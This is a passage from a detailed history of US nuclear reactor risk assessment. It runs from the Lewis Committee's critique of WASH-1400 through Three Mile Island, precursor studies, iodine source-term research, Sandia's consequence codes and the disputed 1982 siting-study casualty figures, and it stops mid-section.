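The committee was harshest about the study's use of the geometric mean for common-cause failures. In one case the team estimated the probability that three neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to insert. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands. If one in a hundred rod failures disables all three, they fail together once in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two limits, which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in two million, some 500 times higher, and the study had no evidence that favored one kind of average over the other. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the committee wrote. It thought the NRC's staff should have stopped defending the calculation long before.

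Operating experience gave a better estimate for the shutdown system as a whole. In 659 reactor-years in the United States and abroad, the NRC's staff counted one case of a disabled system, caused by the defective relays at the West German reactor. With monthly tests, such a defect would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The system would therefore fail about 6 of every 100,000 times the plant needed it, four to five times as often as the study had estimated. One event is weak evidence, but tests at the Monticello plant in Minnesota had revealed a similar defect before the plant started operating. The Environmental Protection Agency was therefore right that the study's figure was too low, though perhaps not by a factor of ten.

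The committee was more forgiving about other statistical choices. It thought the lognormal curves would rarely cause errors of more than a factor of two or three. It also accepted expert judgment as a source of probabilities, noting that racetrack odds, which are also only opinions, match the results remarkably well over time.

The committee was sure that the factor of 5 the study gave as its overall uncertainty was too small, but did not have time to calculate a better number. The factor did not account for differences between the two reactors studied and the other 98. At Peach Bottom, for example, certain pumps stopped automatically if the reactor failed to shut down, which cut the calculated chance of a melt in such an accident tenfold. Many other reactors lacked this feature. The team had also failed to carry some uncertainties through to the final result, including those about how containments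 fail.

### Earthquakes, design mistakes and operators

The study's conclusion that earthquakes hardly mattered rested on the same geometric mean. The team also made the simpler mistake of calculating the chance that a pair of safety systems would fail without allowing for the number of pairs. Ten systems, for instance, form 45 pairs. In 1976, T. Hsieh and David Okrent of the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more detailed analysis that allowed for errors in design and construction, and they found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. The committee did not think anyone had yet done enough work to settle the question.

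Design mistakes are a problem for any fault tree, because failure records show how often a valve sticks but may not reveal a flaw that appears only in an emergency. The committee gave an example from Surry, where some of the emergency pumps turned out to have less inlet pressure than the manufacturer specified.

None of the committee's seven members was an expert on human error. The specialists they consulted thought the study had done well with poor data, much of it from outside the nuclear industry. The committee suspected that the study had underrated operators' ability to rescue a plant, as they had at Browns Ferry. But it also suspected that the study had overlooked some accidents in which operators made things much worse, and it saw no way to weigh one effect against the other.

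The members also disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Since 1975 nobody had found a new kind of accident that would double or triple the estimated risk, and some members concluded that anything still missing would raise the estimate by at most a small multiple. Others described a "nagging uncertainty". Von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience. According to Bartel, Budnitz said in 2015 that the study had not missed any important accident sequence and that its frequencies were more or less right. This is the judgment of a participant who later ran the NRC's research office, but he had also criticized the study in 1978.

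### Deaths, doses and evacuation

The consequence model assumed that a dose of 510 rads would kill half the people exposed if they received careful hospital treatment. The committee thought this figure as reasonable as any other, but found that experts' estimates ranged from about 400 rads, which would double the early deaths, to about 600, which would halve them. With only minimal treatment, three times as many people would die, and nobody had shown that the country could treat so many people at once.

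Most of the early deaths the study predicted came from cases in which people left too late. The study assumed this would happen a third of the time, but the committee thought it might well be the norm, which would triple the deaths. The number also depended heavily on how high the plume rose and how fast radioactive material settled on the ground. The committee therefore warned against applying the model to individual sites without more work.

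The cancer dispute was about how to extrapolate from exposed people, such as the atomic bomb survivors, most of whom were still alive. The study assumed that a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers a year for a limited period (the absolute-risk model). In the relative-risk model, a dose raises a person's existing cancer rate by some percentage, so the number of extra cancers grows with age, because cancer is much more common in the old. If all cancers followed the relative-risk model, the study's total would rise by a factor of about 1.5 over 30 years, or 4 over a lifetime. Recent data already suggested this pattern for many cancers, though not for leukemia. The committee, which had no biologists, did not choose between the models. It judged that most of the scholarly disagreement lay within a factor of 5 above the study's values, and certainly within a factor of 10, a range that includes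 the Environmental Protection Agency's factor of 4.

### The replies to critics and the executive summary

The committee blamed both the critics and the study team for the poor quality of the peer review. Many comments were about whether nuclear power was acceptable, and the few good technical ones got lost among them. The study was nearly a foot thick, had no index and was very hard to follow, and the team often evaded valid criticism. One company told the committee that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version.

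Some of the team's replies were wrong. When reviewers worried about contaminated groundwater, the team answered that the strontium reaching even a fairly small river would be well below the permitted concentration. The committee repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the permitted concentration. The team also defended fault trees with a graph of 50 cases in which predicted failure rates came within a factor of 4 of the observed ones. It did not mention that the cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part whose own rate is known.

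Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's graphs "early fatalities", but the team had not done so. The committee found that the summary played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of their probabilities. Its tone was "generally soothing", and it was really a statement to the public about reactor safety. The committee thought the NRC should have published any comparison with other risks separately.

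### Why the committee would not say which way the study erred

The committee said it could not tell whether the true risk was higher or lower than the study's estimate. Fires, earthquakes and common-cause failures suggested that the estimate was too low. Other factors suggested that it was too high, because the study gave operators little credit for improvising and often used the pessimistic assumptions customary in regulation. Its "smoothing" of the release categories, which the committee called "plain wrong", had also raised the estimate. The committee knew the direction of many errors but not their size, so it could not work out their net effect.

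Lewis repeated this position on television, in the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He said he had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but he was sure that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. EPRI, the utilities' research institute and Loewenstein's employer, disagreed, arguing that the study was too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most and was probably quite pessimistic.

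The committee still wanted the NRC to use the method more, and faster. A comparison of two accidents at the same plant can be useful even if nobody trusts the estimate of total risk, because some of the errors affect both estimates being compared. The committee saw little sign that the study's findings on transients, small leaks and human error were reflected in the NRC's priorities for research and regulation.

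### What the Commission withdrew

In 1975 the NRC had announced the study as a "soundly based and impressive work" and had repeated its comparisons with other risks. On January 18, 1979, the commissioners accepted the Lewis Committee's findings and issued a new policy statement, with instructions to the staff. The NRC treated each part of the study differently:

| Part of the study | The Commission's position in January 1979 |
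|---|---|
| Executive summary | Withdrew any past endorsement, "explicit or implicit" |
| Estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident | Did not regard it as reliable |
| Probabilities of particular events | Staff could compare designs or requirements with them, but could not make them the main basis for a regulatory decision |
| Consequence model | Staff could use it as secondary evidence in comparisons, but could not base licensing decisions for individual sites on it until someone had improved and tested it |
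| Risk assessment as a method | Supported wider use in regulation, where the data were good enough |

The staff also had to send the committee's report to every known recipient of the study, and could no longer distribute the study without it. Staff members who compared reactor risks with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below what experience could confirm. This last requirement was close to von Hippel's objection, which had appeared only in footnotes to the committee's report.

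The newspapers left out most of these distinctions. *The New York Times* reported that the NRC had revoked its support for the study, and *The Washington Post* reported that the agency had called the report unreliable. The Commission had called only the overall risk estimate unreliable, and it had not withdrawn the study itself.

The staff nevertheless took the decision as a warning. Tom Murley, who later headed reactor regulation at the NRC, recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Wellock. Interest in risk assessment revived after the Three Mile Island accident, two months after the decision.

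## Three Mile Island, near-miss statistics and the reassessed radioactive release

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed the steam generators had stopped, and the backup pumps could not deliver water because two valves were closed. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it while the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. According to EPRI Journal (1980), the standard readings suggested that the reactor was overfilling. The operators shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

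WASH-1400 had ranked small losses of coolant and human error among the main dangers. But Bartel points out that it had no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they misread a meter. Surry's reactor came from Westinghouse and Three Mile Island's from Babcock & Wilcox, and their steam generators were so different that the two plants' accident sequences cannot be compared directly.

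The risk from a stuck relief valve depended on the reactor's maker. Robert Bernero, the NRC's director of risk analysis, said in a 1982 briefing that the valve opened so rarely at a Westinghouse plant that a stuck one added little to the risk. The briefing is transcribed in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"*. The difference between makers was an example of what the Lewis Committee had warned about, that two reactors might not represent the other 98.

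At Three Mile Island, the containment held and little radiation reached the public. Bartel calls WASH-1400 prescient about this outcome, which is a little generous because the study's reassuring result for Surry was about molten fuel sinking through the containment floor, and the fuel at Three Mile Island never left the reactor vessel.

### What one accident implies about a frequency

By the end of 1979, US light-water reactors had run for 432 reactor-years. One accident in that time suggests a rate of about 1 in 400 per reactor-year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 78. If WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 was right, there was a 2 percent chance of at least one core melt by then. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, the chance was about 10 percent. The accident therefore counted against the estimate without refuting it. Exactly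 one accident would be about 17 times as likely at a true rate of 1 in 400 as at 1 in 20,000.

The result also depends on which reactors one counts. Including all commercial reactors in the non-communist world, which had run for about 1,500 reactor-years by 1982, would cut the observed rate to roughly a quarter. NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino raised another difficulty at the briefing, using the example of a bag that holds one orange ball and nine white ones. If someone happens to draw the orange ball first, the odds don't change, but anyone who has seen only that draw will badly misjudge them.

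The accident revived PRA mainly because it supported WASH-1400's list of dangers. According to the NRC's short history, the official commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 Palladino considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and research priorities. Levine's research office had already begun to fill the gaps the Lewis Committee identified. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on earthquakes, and Sandia on fires and human error.

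### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than core melts, and the Lewis Committee had recommended analyzing them with WASH-1400's methods. The NRC gave the job to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which used a contractor, Science Applications. The resulting report was *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982). A precursor is an event that could form part of a chain leading to core damage, such as a stuck relief valve or the failure of a whole safety system.

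The analysts started with about 19,400 reports that plant owners had filed between 1969 and 1979. They first picked out 529, looking for multiple failures, complete failures of a safety system, losses of grid power and anything else an experienced reader found suspicious. A closer review left 169 precursors. The team rechecked a tenth of the reports, found four precursors it had missed, and estimated that it had caught about 83 percent of those in the files.

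The team also used the reports to estimate failure rates. Auxiliary feedwater, the backup water supply that failed at Three Mile Island, had failed eight times. The team counted a failure as 1 if nobody could have fixed it within 20 to 30 minutes, as 0.5 if someone could have fixed it at the equipment, and usually as 0.1 if an operator could easily have fixed it from the control room. Three Mile Island counted as 0.5, because the closed valves were easy to open but hard to notice in the confusion. The eight failures added up to 6.1. Plants did not report successful starts, so the team estimated from testing schedules that the systems had been needed about 5,600 times. The resulting failure rate was 1.1 in 1,000, about 30 times the rate in WASH-1400.

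Next, the team put each precursor on an event tree and calculated the chance that it would have led to severe core damage. One case came from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, where the emergency diesel generators were unavailable for 7.5 hours. Nothing else went wrong, so the team considered what would have happened if the grid had failed during those hours. Plants lost grid power for half an hour or more about 0.041 times a year.

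| Step in the Calvert Cliffs case | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The grid fails during the 7.5 hours | 0.000035 | 3.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| The plant's own turbine cannot keep supplying the plant | 0.75 | 2.6 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| The crew cannot get the diesels going in time | 0.5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| The steam-driven feedwater pump also fails | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |

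The other branches of the tree add almost nothing, so the estimate is 1.3 in a million. The first of the four numbers comes from operating records, and the other three are engineering judgments. Halving each of those three would reduce the estimate to an eighth of its size.

The team called 52 of the precursors significant because each had about a 1 in 1,000 or greater chance of leading to severe core damage. Human error played a part in 38 percent of these. The data were too sparse to show whether older plants did better or worse than new ones.

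### From near misses to a national rate

To estimate an overall frequency, the team used only cases in which an accident had begun, so it left out Calvert Cliffs. It added up the chances of core damage in these cases and divided the sum by 432 reactor-years. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was damaged. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry counted as 0.39. A 1978 accident at Rancho Seco in California, which began when a dropped light bulb shorted out instruments, counted as 0.25. These three made up about 82 percent of the total. The result was 4.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup> per reactor-year, or about one core-damage accident in 220 reactor-years.

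Minarick thought this figure was about three times too high. The calculation counted a system that had failed as a complete failure but still gave one that had worked some chance of failing, so it produced more failures than had occurred. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 1.7 × 10<sup>-3</sup>. That is below the rate from Three Mile Island alone, 1 in 432 (2.3 × 10<sup>-3</sup>), so the correction must have discounted the real accident as well as the near misses.

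The range for severe core damage was 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's estimate for core melt, though the two are not quite the same because severe damage can stop short of a melt. Bernero advised treating the new result as accurate only to the nearest power of ten, but still thought it well above WASH-1400's. One reason for the difference was that small losses of coolant had occurred about ten times as often as WASH-1400 had assumed. Another was that WASH-1400 had left out some accidents. Bernero said the one at Rancho Seco "wasn't even in the book."

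### The industry's recalculation

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded after Three Mile Island, reanalyzed the significant precursors one by one. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497 "Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents"* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares INPO's results with those in NUREG/CR-2497. INPO's figures were lower in all but one of the cases it recalculated, often by a factor of ten or more. For Rancho Seco, INPO's figure was less than 0.0004, compared with 0.25 in NUREG/CR-2497.

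Browns Ferry shows where such gaps came from:

| Browns Ferry fire | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing high-pressure water supply | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Chance of being unable to lower the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Chance of losing low-pressure water supply | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of severe core damage | 0.39 | under 0.0036 |

Most of the difference is in the first row. Forty minutes after shutdown, the core needed about 218 gallons of water a minute, but the control rod drive pump that kept running delivered only about 100. The crew could have raised the flow to about 225 by opening a single valve, but did not. Oak Ridge did not count this option or repairs to other pumps. INPO used a fault tree from WASH-1400 that included some of these possibilities, so its result is close to WASH-1400's figure of 1 in 300.

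Both numbers are estimates. The fire did not damage the core, but this favors 0.0036 over 0.39 only slightly, because even the higher figure implies a 61 percent chance of no core damage. Basin and colleagues worked for Science Applications, the same firm as Minarick and Kukielka, so they were not entirely independent. They nonetheless concluded that the study's frequency was only an indicator of past performance, and that comparing it with a PRA's core melt frequency meant little by itself, but they defended the study's ranking of events, which needs less precision.

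INPO's corrections could not lower the national rate much, because INPO also gave Three Mile Island a value of 1. Substituting its figures for all the other events reduces the sum from about 1.9 to little more than 1, and the rate to roughly 1 in 420. A much lower rate requires counting more reactor-years or treating Three Mile Island differently. The NRC's reactor regulation staff favored treating it differently and argued that counting the accident as 1 biased the estimate, according to the minutes of a subcommittee meeting of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS 1983). An analyst could instead treat the stuck valve as the precursor and estimate how often a crew would then make the mistakes that followed.

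In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant by the same maker as Three Mile Island, also cut back their emergency pumps while a relief valve was stuck open, though they recovered in time. The precursor study gave this case a low probability of core damage because, Minarick told the subcommittee, the plant's report did not include enough information about what had happened to the pumps. The method thus underrated perhaps the clearest warning of Three Mile Island, even though the analysts already knew about that accident when they read the files.

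The NRC continued the program, which became more useful as the record grew longer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, a follow-up on 1980 and 1981, found signs that the average frequency had fallen, though not all the underlying decreases were statistically significant. The series was still running in 2000, when *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Belles, Cletcher and colleagues, 2000) covered the events of 1998.

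### Where the iodine went

Three Mile Island released millions of curies of xenon, an inert gas, but only about 15 curies of iodine-131. (The curie is a unit of radioactivity.) Iodine matters because the thyroid gland absorbs it. The core had held tens of millions of curies of iodine-131, so less than one part in a million escaped. A 1957 fire in an air-cooled reactor at Windscale in England had released about 20,000 curies. Licensing rules had long assumed that most of a core's iodine would leave the fuel as a vapor and drift about the containment.

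In August 1980 William Stratton of Los Alamos and Anthony Malinauskas and David Campbell of Oak Ridge wrote to John Ahearne, then the NRC's chairman, to propose an explanation. Fission produces about ten times as many cesium atoms as iodine atoms, and the two combine readily into cesium iodide, a salt. Cesium iodide boils at about 2,300 °F, compared with 363 °F for pure iodine, so it condenses into particles or onto metal soon after it leaves the hot fuel. It also dissolves easily in water, and the iodine tends to stay dissolved. If iodine usually took this form in an accident, the standard calculations might greatly overstate the releases from water-cooled reactors.

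The water has to stay alkaline or neutral to hold the iodine, because in acidic water radiation turns dissolved iodine back into a vapor. Some iodine also forms organic compounds that are hard to trap.

When iodine travels as particles, its escape depends on how long they stay in the air. Particles collide and stick together, and larger ones fall faster, at a speed roughly proportional to the square of their diameter. A particle as dense as water and 0.005 millimeters across falls about 0.75 millimeters a second. In well-mixed air in a room 20 meters high, about 13 percent of such particles settle out each hour, so 87 percent are still in the air if the building breaks open after one hour, and only 4 percent if it breaks open after a day. Sprays remove particles faster by washing them out of the air. Pools trap particles when gas bubbles through the water, and how well they do so depends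 on particle size and the depth and temperature of the pool.

Time and water could therefore greatly reduce a release, but only when they were available. The NRC's first technical review, NUREG-0772, reached much the same conclusion in 1981. It accepted that cesium iodide would be the main form of iodine in most accidents. But if the containment failed early or the release bypassed it, the chemical form made much less difference, because particles could escape too. Those accidents dominated the estimated risk.

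### Why there was no uniform reduction

Battelle's laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, then calculated releases for specific hypothetical accidents at five plants: Surry, Peach Bottom, Zion, Sequoyah and Grand Gulf. Its linked computer programs tracked radioactive material from the fuel through the reactor's pipes and into the containment. They accounted for material deposited inside the pipes, which WASH-1400 had mostly ignored.

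The results depended on the accident sequence. For the station blackout at Surry, later analysts judged the containment stronger than WASH-1400 had. If it held for many hours, most of the particles would settle inside it, and far less iodine would escape than the 70 percent estimated in WASH-1400. This assumed that neither burning hydrogen nor molten fuel sprayed from the vessel under pressure would break the containment early, and experts had not resolved either question.

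The results were much less reassuring for the Surry accident in which two check valves fail. The pipe would break outside the containment, so the sprays and the strength of the building would not help, although water covering the break could still trap much of the material. At Peach Bottom, the large pool would catch particles that passed through it. But if molten fuel had melted through the vessel and the small containment failed above the pool, later releases could bypass the water. Molten fuel also reacts with concrete, which drives off elements such as strontium and lanthanum that do not evaporate easily. In some cases the new calculations gave larger releases of these elements than WASH-1400 had.

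The nuclear industry's research program, the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking, argued in 1984 that releases would probably be much smaller than earlier studies had calculated, according to Bartel. The program's purpose was to head off new rules on severe accidents, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution but does not show that they were wrong.

The NRC asked the American Physical Society to review the science. The society's study group, led by the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, reported in 1985 that many releases appeared smaller than WASH-1400 had estimated. The group would not extend this conclusion to every accident at every reactor, and it called for more research on how molten fuel interacts with concrete and how containments fail. In 1986 the NRC's own reassessment, NUREG-0956, endorsed the new methods and also found that releases depended heavily on the plant and the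 accident. Reducing all the old estimates by a single factor, such as ten, would have been wrong in the most important cases. The 2011 Fukushima accident showed that water-cooled reactors can release vastly more iodine than Three Mile Island did.

The licensing assumptions changed last. Under a 1962 rule of thumb, designers assumed that half the core's iodine entered the containment at once, mostly as vapor, and that half of that soon stuck to surfaces. In 1995 the NRC replaced this rule with NUREG-1465, which spreads the release over hours and treats at least 95 percent of the iodine as cesium iodide. For a pressurized-water reactor whose fuel melts through the vessel, the new figures have 75 percent of the core's iodine entering the containment, compared with half under the old rule.

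## Sandia's consequence codes and the 1982 siting study

A Level 3 calculation starts with a source term and estimates the resulting deaths and costs. The NRC does this with computer programs called consequence codes, and Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico has developed the main ones. By 1981 one of these codes had produced estimates of up to 100,000 early deaths from a single accident. A congressional subcommittee released the estimates in November 1982, before Sandia had published its report.

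### From a release to a dose

*Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues, 1982) describes how CRAC2, the code of that time, worked. The user specified how much of each radioactive substance escaped, when, at what height and with how much heat. The code then calculated how the cloud moved downwind and how far it spread.

It did this with the Gaussian plume equation, which assumes that the cloud is densest along its centerline and thins out in a bell curve, both sideways and vertically. For air at ground level, the equation is:

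C = Q / (π u σ<sub>y</sub> σ<sub>z</sub>) × exp(−y² / 2σ<sub>y</sub>²) × exp(−H² / 2σ<sub>z</sub>²)

C is the concentration in the air, Q the amount released per second, u the wind speed, y the sideways distance from the centerline and H the height of the plume's center. The terms σ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. Both grow with distance downwind, faster on a sunny afternoon than on a clear, still night. If Q is the total release instead of the rate, C becomes the concentration added up over the time the plume takes to pass, the quantity used to calculate dose.

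Suppose a reactor releases 1 million curies of iodine-131 at ground level, a little over 1 percent of what a large core holds, and the wind blows at 5 meters a second. Five miles downwind, σ<sub>y</sub> is about 500 meters and σ<sub>z</sub> about 100. On the centerline both exponential terms equal 1, so the exposure is 1,000,000 / (π × 5 × 500 × 100), or about 1.3 curie-seconds per cubic meter. A person outdoors breathes a cubic meter of air in about 3,000 seconds and so inhales roughly 0.0004 curies. Each inhaled curie gives an adult's thyroid about a million rem, so the thyroid dose is about 400 rem.

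Someone a kilometer to the side would get 14 percent of that. If a calm night halved the wind speed and both spreads, the dose on the centerline would be eight times as high, though over a narrower strip of land.

This example covers one substance, one organ and one route into the body. CRAC2 tracked 54 radioactive substances. It also counted radiation from the passing cloud and contaminated ground, and doses from inhaling dust stirred up again by the wind and eating contaminated food.

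The plume also loses material as it travels. In dry weather, the amount that settles on each square meter is the exposure multiplied by a deposition velocity. At 1 centimeter a second, a common assumption, the plume in the example would leave about 0.013 curies of iodine on each square meter under its centerline. Rain brings down much more, so a shower can make one town's streets dangerously radioactive and spare the towns beyond it.

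### Weather, evacuation and harm

Like WASH-1400's model, CRAC2 used a year of hourly weather records. It sorted these 8,760 hours into groups, such as hours when rain began at a certain distance from the plant, and ran the calculation for about 100 weather sequences drawn from the groups. It then weighted each sequence by how common its group was. Sampling by group made it less likely that rare but important weather would be missed.

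Within a weather sequence, wind speed and atmospheric stability changed from hour to hour, but wind direction stayed constant. The code calculated the chance that the plume would head for a particular town from records of how often the wind blew in each direction. It produced a range of results with their probabilities, from which analysts could take the average over all weather or the worst case.

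In most of its runs, Sandia assumed that everyone within 10 miles would drive directly away from the plant at 10 miles an hour. The delay before they left was one hour in 30 percent of cases, three hours in 40 percent and five hours in 30 percent. For the largest release at Indian Point, the average number of early deaths was 830 with this mixture of delays, 180 if everyone left after one hour, 1,400 if everyone left after five hours, and 3,600 if nobody did anything.

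Sheltering also reduced deaths. If people within 10 miles stayed indoors and moved away six hours after the plume had passed, the average was 560 deaths where most houses had basements and 1,200 where few did.

The code estimated costs by adding up the expense of evacuating and relocating people, the value of lost crops and milk, the cost of decontamination, and the losses from unusable land and buildings. It assumed the authorities would close any land where the long-term dose would exceed a limit. As a result, cutting the cesium release by 90 percent reduced cancer deaths by only about a quarter but the area of closed land by 85 percent.

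### From CRAC to MACCS

The original code, CRAC, was developed for WASH-1400. Besides its new weather sampling, CRAC2 had revised treatments of plume rise, rain, evacuation and cancer risk. Aldrich and colleagues report that the two codes gave similar results in an international comparison.

Sandia then replaced CRAC2 with MACCS. Jow, Sprung and colleagues set out its models in *MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System (MACCS)* in 1990. MELCOR is Sandia's code for what happens inside the plant, and it can supply the source term. MACCS divides a long release into segments, so that later parts of the plume can leave in a different direction if the wind has shifted. It also treats the emergency, the months after it and the long term as separate phases with their own protective measures. An expanded version, MACCS2, followed in the late 1990s. *MACCS Theory Manual*, by Bixler and Nosek, describes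 the current code, which can handle up to 150 radioactive substances. The NRC used MACCS for SOARCA, including the three studies that Ghosh, Bixler and colleagues (2022) cover in *Summary of the Uncertainty Analyses*.

The NRC pays for MACCS, and Sandia develops and maintains it. People outside the government can run it if they request a copy and accept the NRC's terms. It has nearly 500 users, including Department of Energy contractors and organizations abroad.

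Outsiders can therefore check an official result, but only if they also get the source term, the weather file, the population data and the evacuation assumptions. Changing any of these inputs can change the answer severalfold. Even a perfect match shows only that both parties ran the same program on the same data. Finding a mistake in the program's physics requires a different model.

The plume equation is the most obvious possible source of error because it assumes that the wind carries each part of the plume in a straight line. Real plumes bend around hills and turn with sea breezes. CRACIT, another code of the early 1980s, let the plume turn with the wind. According to Aldrich and colleagues, its results indicated that this might affect risk less than one would expect, but they still wanted a thorough study, especially for sites in complex terrain. Errors in direction partly cancel out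 when results are averaged over a year of weather, since a plume that misses one town may hit another, but they may not cancel out in a single accident or in the worst case.

RAC, a consulting firm, later tested MACCS for a waste-treatment plant at Hanford against models that follow separate puffs of material through changing winds. RAC reported that the default deposition velocity in MACCS was too high, which removed too much material from the air too soon, but that pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the code more than made up for this.

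Sandia National Laboratories' *HYSPLIT/MACCS Atmospheric Dispersion Model Technical Documentation and Benchmark Analysis* (2022) describes a new option that replaces the plume equation with HYSPLIT, a US weather agency model that can follow changing winds. The straight-line plume is also unreliable very close to a plant, where buildings disturb the wind. Clayton (2021) added models for that area in *Implementation of Additional Models into the MACCS Code for Nearfield Consequence Analysis*.

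### A study of sites, with the same reactor at each

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted new rules on where companies could build reactors. Its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* lists this among the tasks in the agency's post-accident action plan. The NRC announced the rulemaking in July 1980 and hired Sandia to provide the technical basis, including how population, weather and emergency plans affect the harm from an accident.

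Since the rules were to apply to any design, the NRC's staff defined five standard releases, called siting source terms or SST1 to SST5:

| Release | What happens | Share of the core's iodine released | NRC's typical frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST1 | Core melts, nearly all safety systems fail, containment breaks open | 45 percent | 1 in 100,000 |
| SST2 | Core melts, containment leaks badly, but sprays or similar systems work | 0.3 percent | 1 in 50,000 |
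| SST3 | Core melts through the floor, other systems work | 0.02 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| SST4 | Modest core damage, containment systems partly work | 1 part in 10 million | none given |
| SST5 | Limited core damage, safety systems work | 1 part in 100 million | none given |

The frequencies could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100 for a particular design. Sandia acknowledged in the study that the release fractions came from older work that the iodine research had called into question. When Sandia cut the SST1 release of everything except the inert gases to a tenth, the calculated average number of early deaths at Indian Point fell to about a hundredth, because most people's doses dropped below the level that kills quickly.

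Sandia applied the releases to 91 sites where companies were operating reactors or had permission to build them. It used each site's wind directions and its population from the 1970 census. It took other weather data from whichever of 29 weather stations seemed most suitable. Sandia assumed the same hypothetical 1,120-megawatt reactor at every site, although the real ones ranged from 50 to 1,285 megawatts. The study therefore compared sites, and Sandia warned repeatedly that the results did not describe the risk from existing plants.

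SST1 caused nearly all the serious harm, and SST3 to SST5 caused no early deaths. The average number of early deaths after an SST1 release ranged from 0.4 at the best site to 970 at the worst. The average was below 50 at more than half the sites and above 250 at only four. Average cancer deaths varied much less, from 230 to 8,100, because low doses spread over hundreds of miles and differences in population even out over such distances.

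The worst cases usually came from rain that washed the plume onto a city more than 10 miles away. In the model, people there stayed on the contaminated ground for a full day, however high the dose rate. In some weather, a day at 10 miles could give a dose of more than 1,000 rem to the bone marrow, which is almost certainly fatal. At Indian Point, the worst case was 57,000 early deaths, but it fell to 15,000 if the evacuation extended to 25 miles.

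Sandia also had a technical reason to distrust its worst-case results. When it modeled releases at Indian Point using weather from each of the 29 stations, the average number of early deaths varied by less than a factor of two, while the peak varied by about a factor of ten. The researchers attributed much of the variation in the peak to flaws in their weather sampling. They left results expected in fewer than one in a thousand releases off the curves for the 91 sites, and they printed no table of peaks.

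### November 1982

Sandia had given the NRC its raw output on microfiche in 1981, and the NRC passed it to the staff of a House subcommittee on oversight and investigations under Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Science News' *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982) reported the decision to make the estimates public. NIRS's *Impact of a Meltdown at Nuclear Plant*, an antinuclear group's reprint of the figures, dates both the release and *The Washington Post*'s publication of them to November 1. These are its entries for the two plants that drew most attention:

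| Plant | Peak early deaths | Peak early injuries | Peak cancer deaths | "Property damage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | 46,000 | 141,000 | 13,000 | $274 billion |
| Indian Point 3 | 50,000 | 167,000 | 14,000 | $314 billion |
| Salem 1 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 40,000 | $135 billion |
| Salem 2 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 40,000 | $150 billion |

Salem's peak was higher than Indian Point's, even though Salem is in a thinly populated part of southern New Jersey and Indian Point is about 35 miles from midtown Manhattan. A peak depends largely on which city the rain falls on, and Wilmington, Delaware, is less than 20 miles from Salem. No site in the study averaged more than 970 early deaths, so Salem's peak was at least a hundred times its average.

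The NRC's staff briefed the commissioners on November 10, and two days later Sandia National Laboratories wrote to Palladino, the NRC's chairman. Sandia's *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982) accused the newspaper of picking values out of raw output and giving the public a "very distorted and confusing picture". According to the letter, the peak consequences at a given plant would occur about once in a billion years, so Sandia had left them out of its tables because they had "no practical significance".

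The letter was strongest on the cost figures. The $300 billion for Indian Point 3 came from another Sandia report and was a sum of expected accident costs over the plant's remaining 34 years, not the cost of a single accident. The sum had not yet been multiplied by the yearly chance of an accident. With a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year, the expected cost over those years was about $3 million. Dividing $300 billion by 34 gives an average of roughly $9 billion per accident, or somewhat more if the report discounted future costs. NIRS still labels the column "property damage". Its reprint also gives $110,000 billion for the Callaway plant in Missouri, presumably a typing error.

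On November 2, when the public had the most alarming numbers but not the documents needed to check them, the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC for the CRAC2 output, the code's manuals and any list of its known deficiencies. On November 15 the NRC put the raw output and a draft user's guide to the code in its public document room. The covering memo, *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study* (Bernero 1982), warned that only analysts experienced with CRAC2 should use the data. This was sound advice, but few such analysts worked outside the government and its contractors.

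### One calculation, four numbers

Bernero showed how the NRC arrived at one in a billion. The chance of a core melt was 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance that a melt would cause a large release was 1 in 10, and the chance of the worst combination of weather and population was 1 in 10,000. Combined with the results for a standard reactor at Indian Point, these chances give four quite different descriptions of the same danger:

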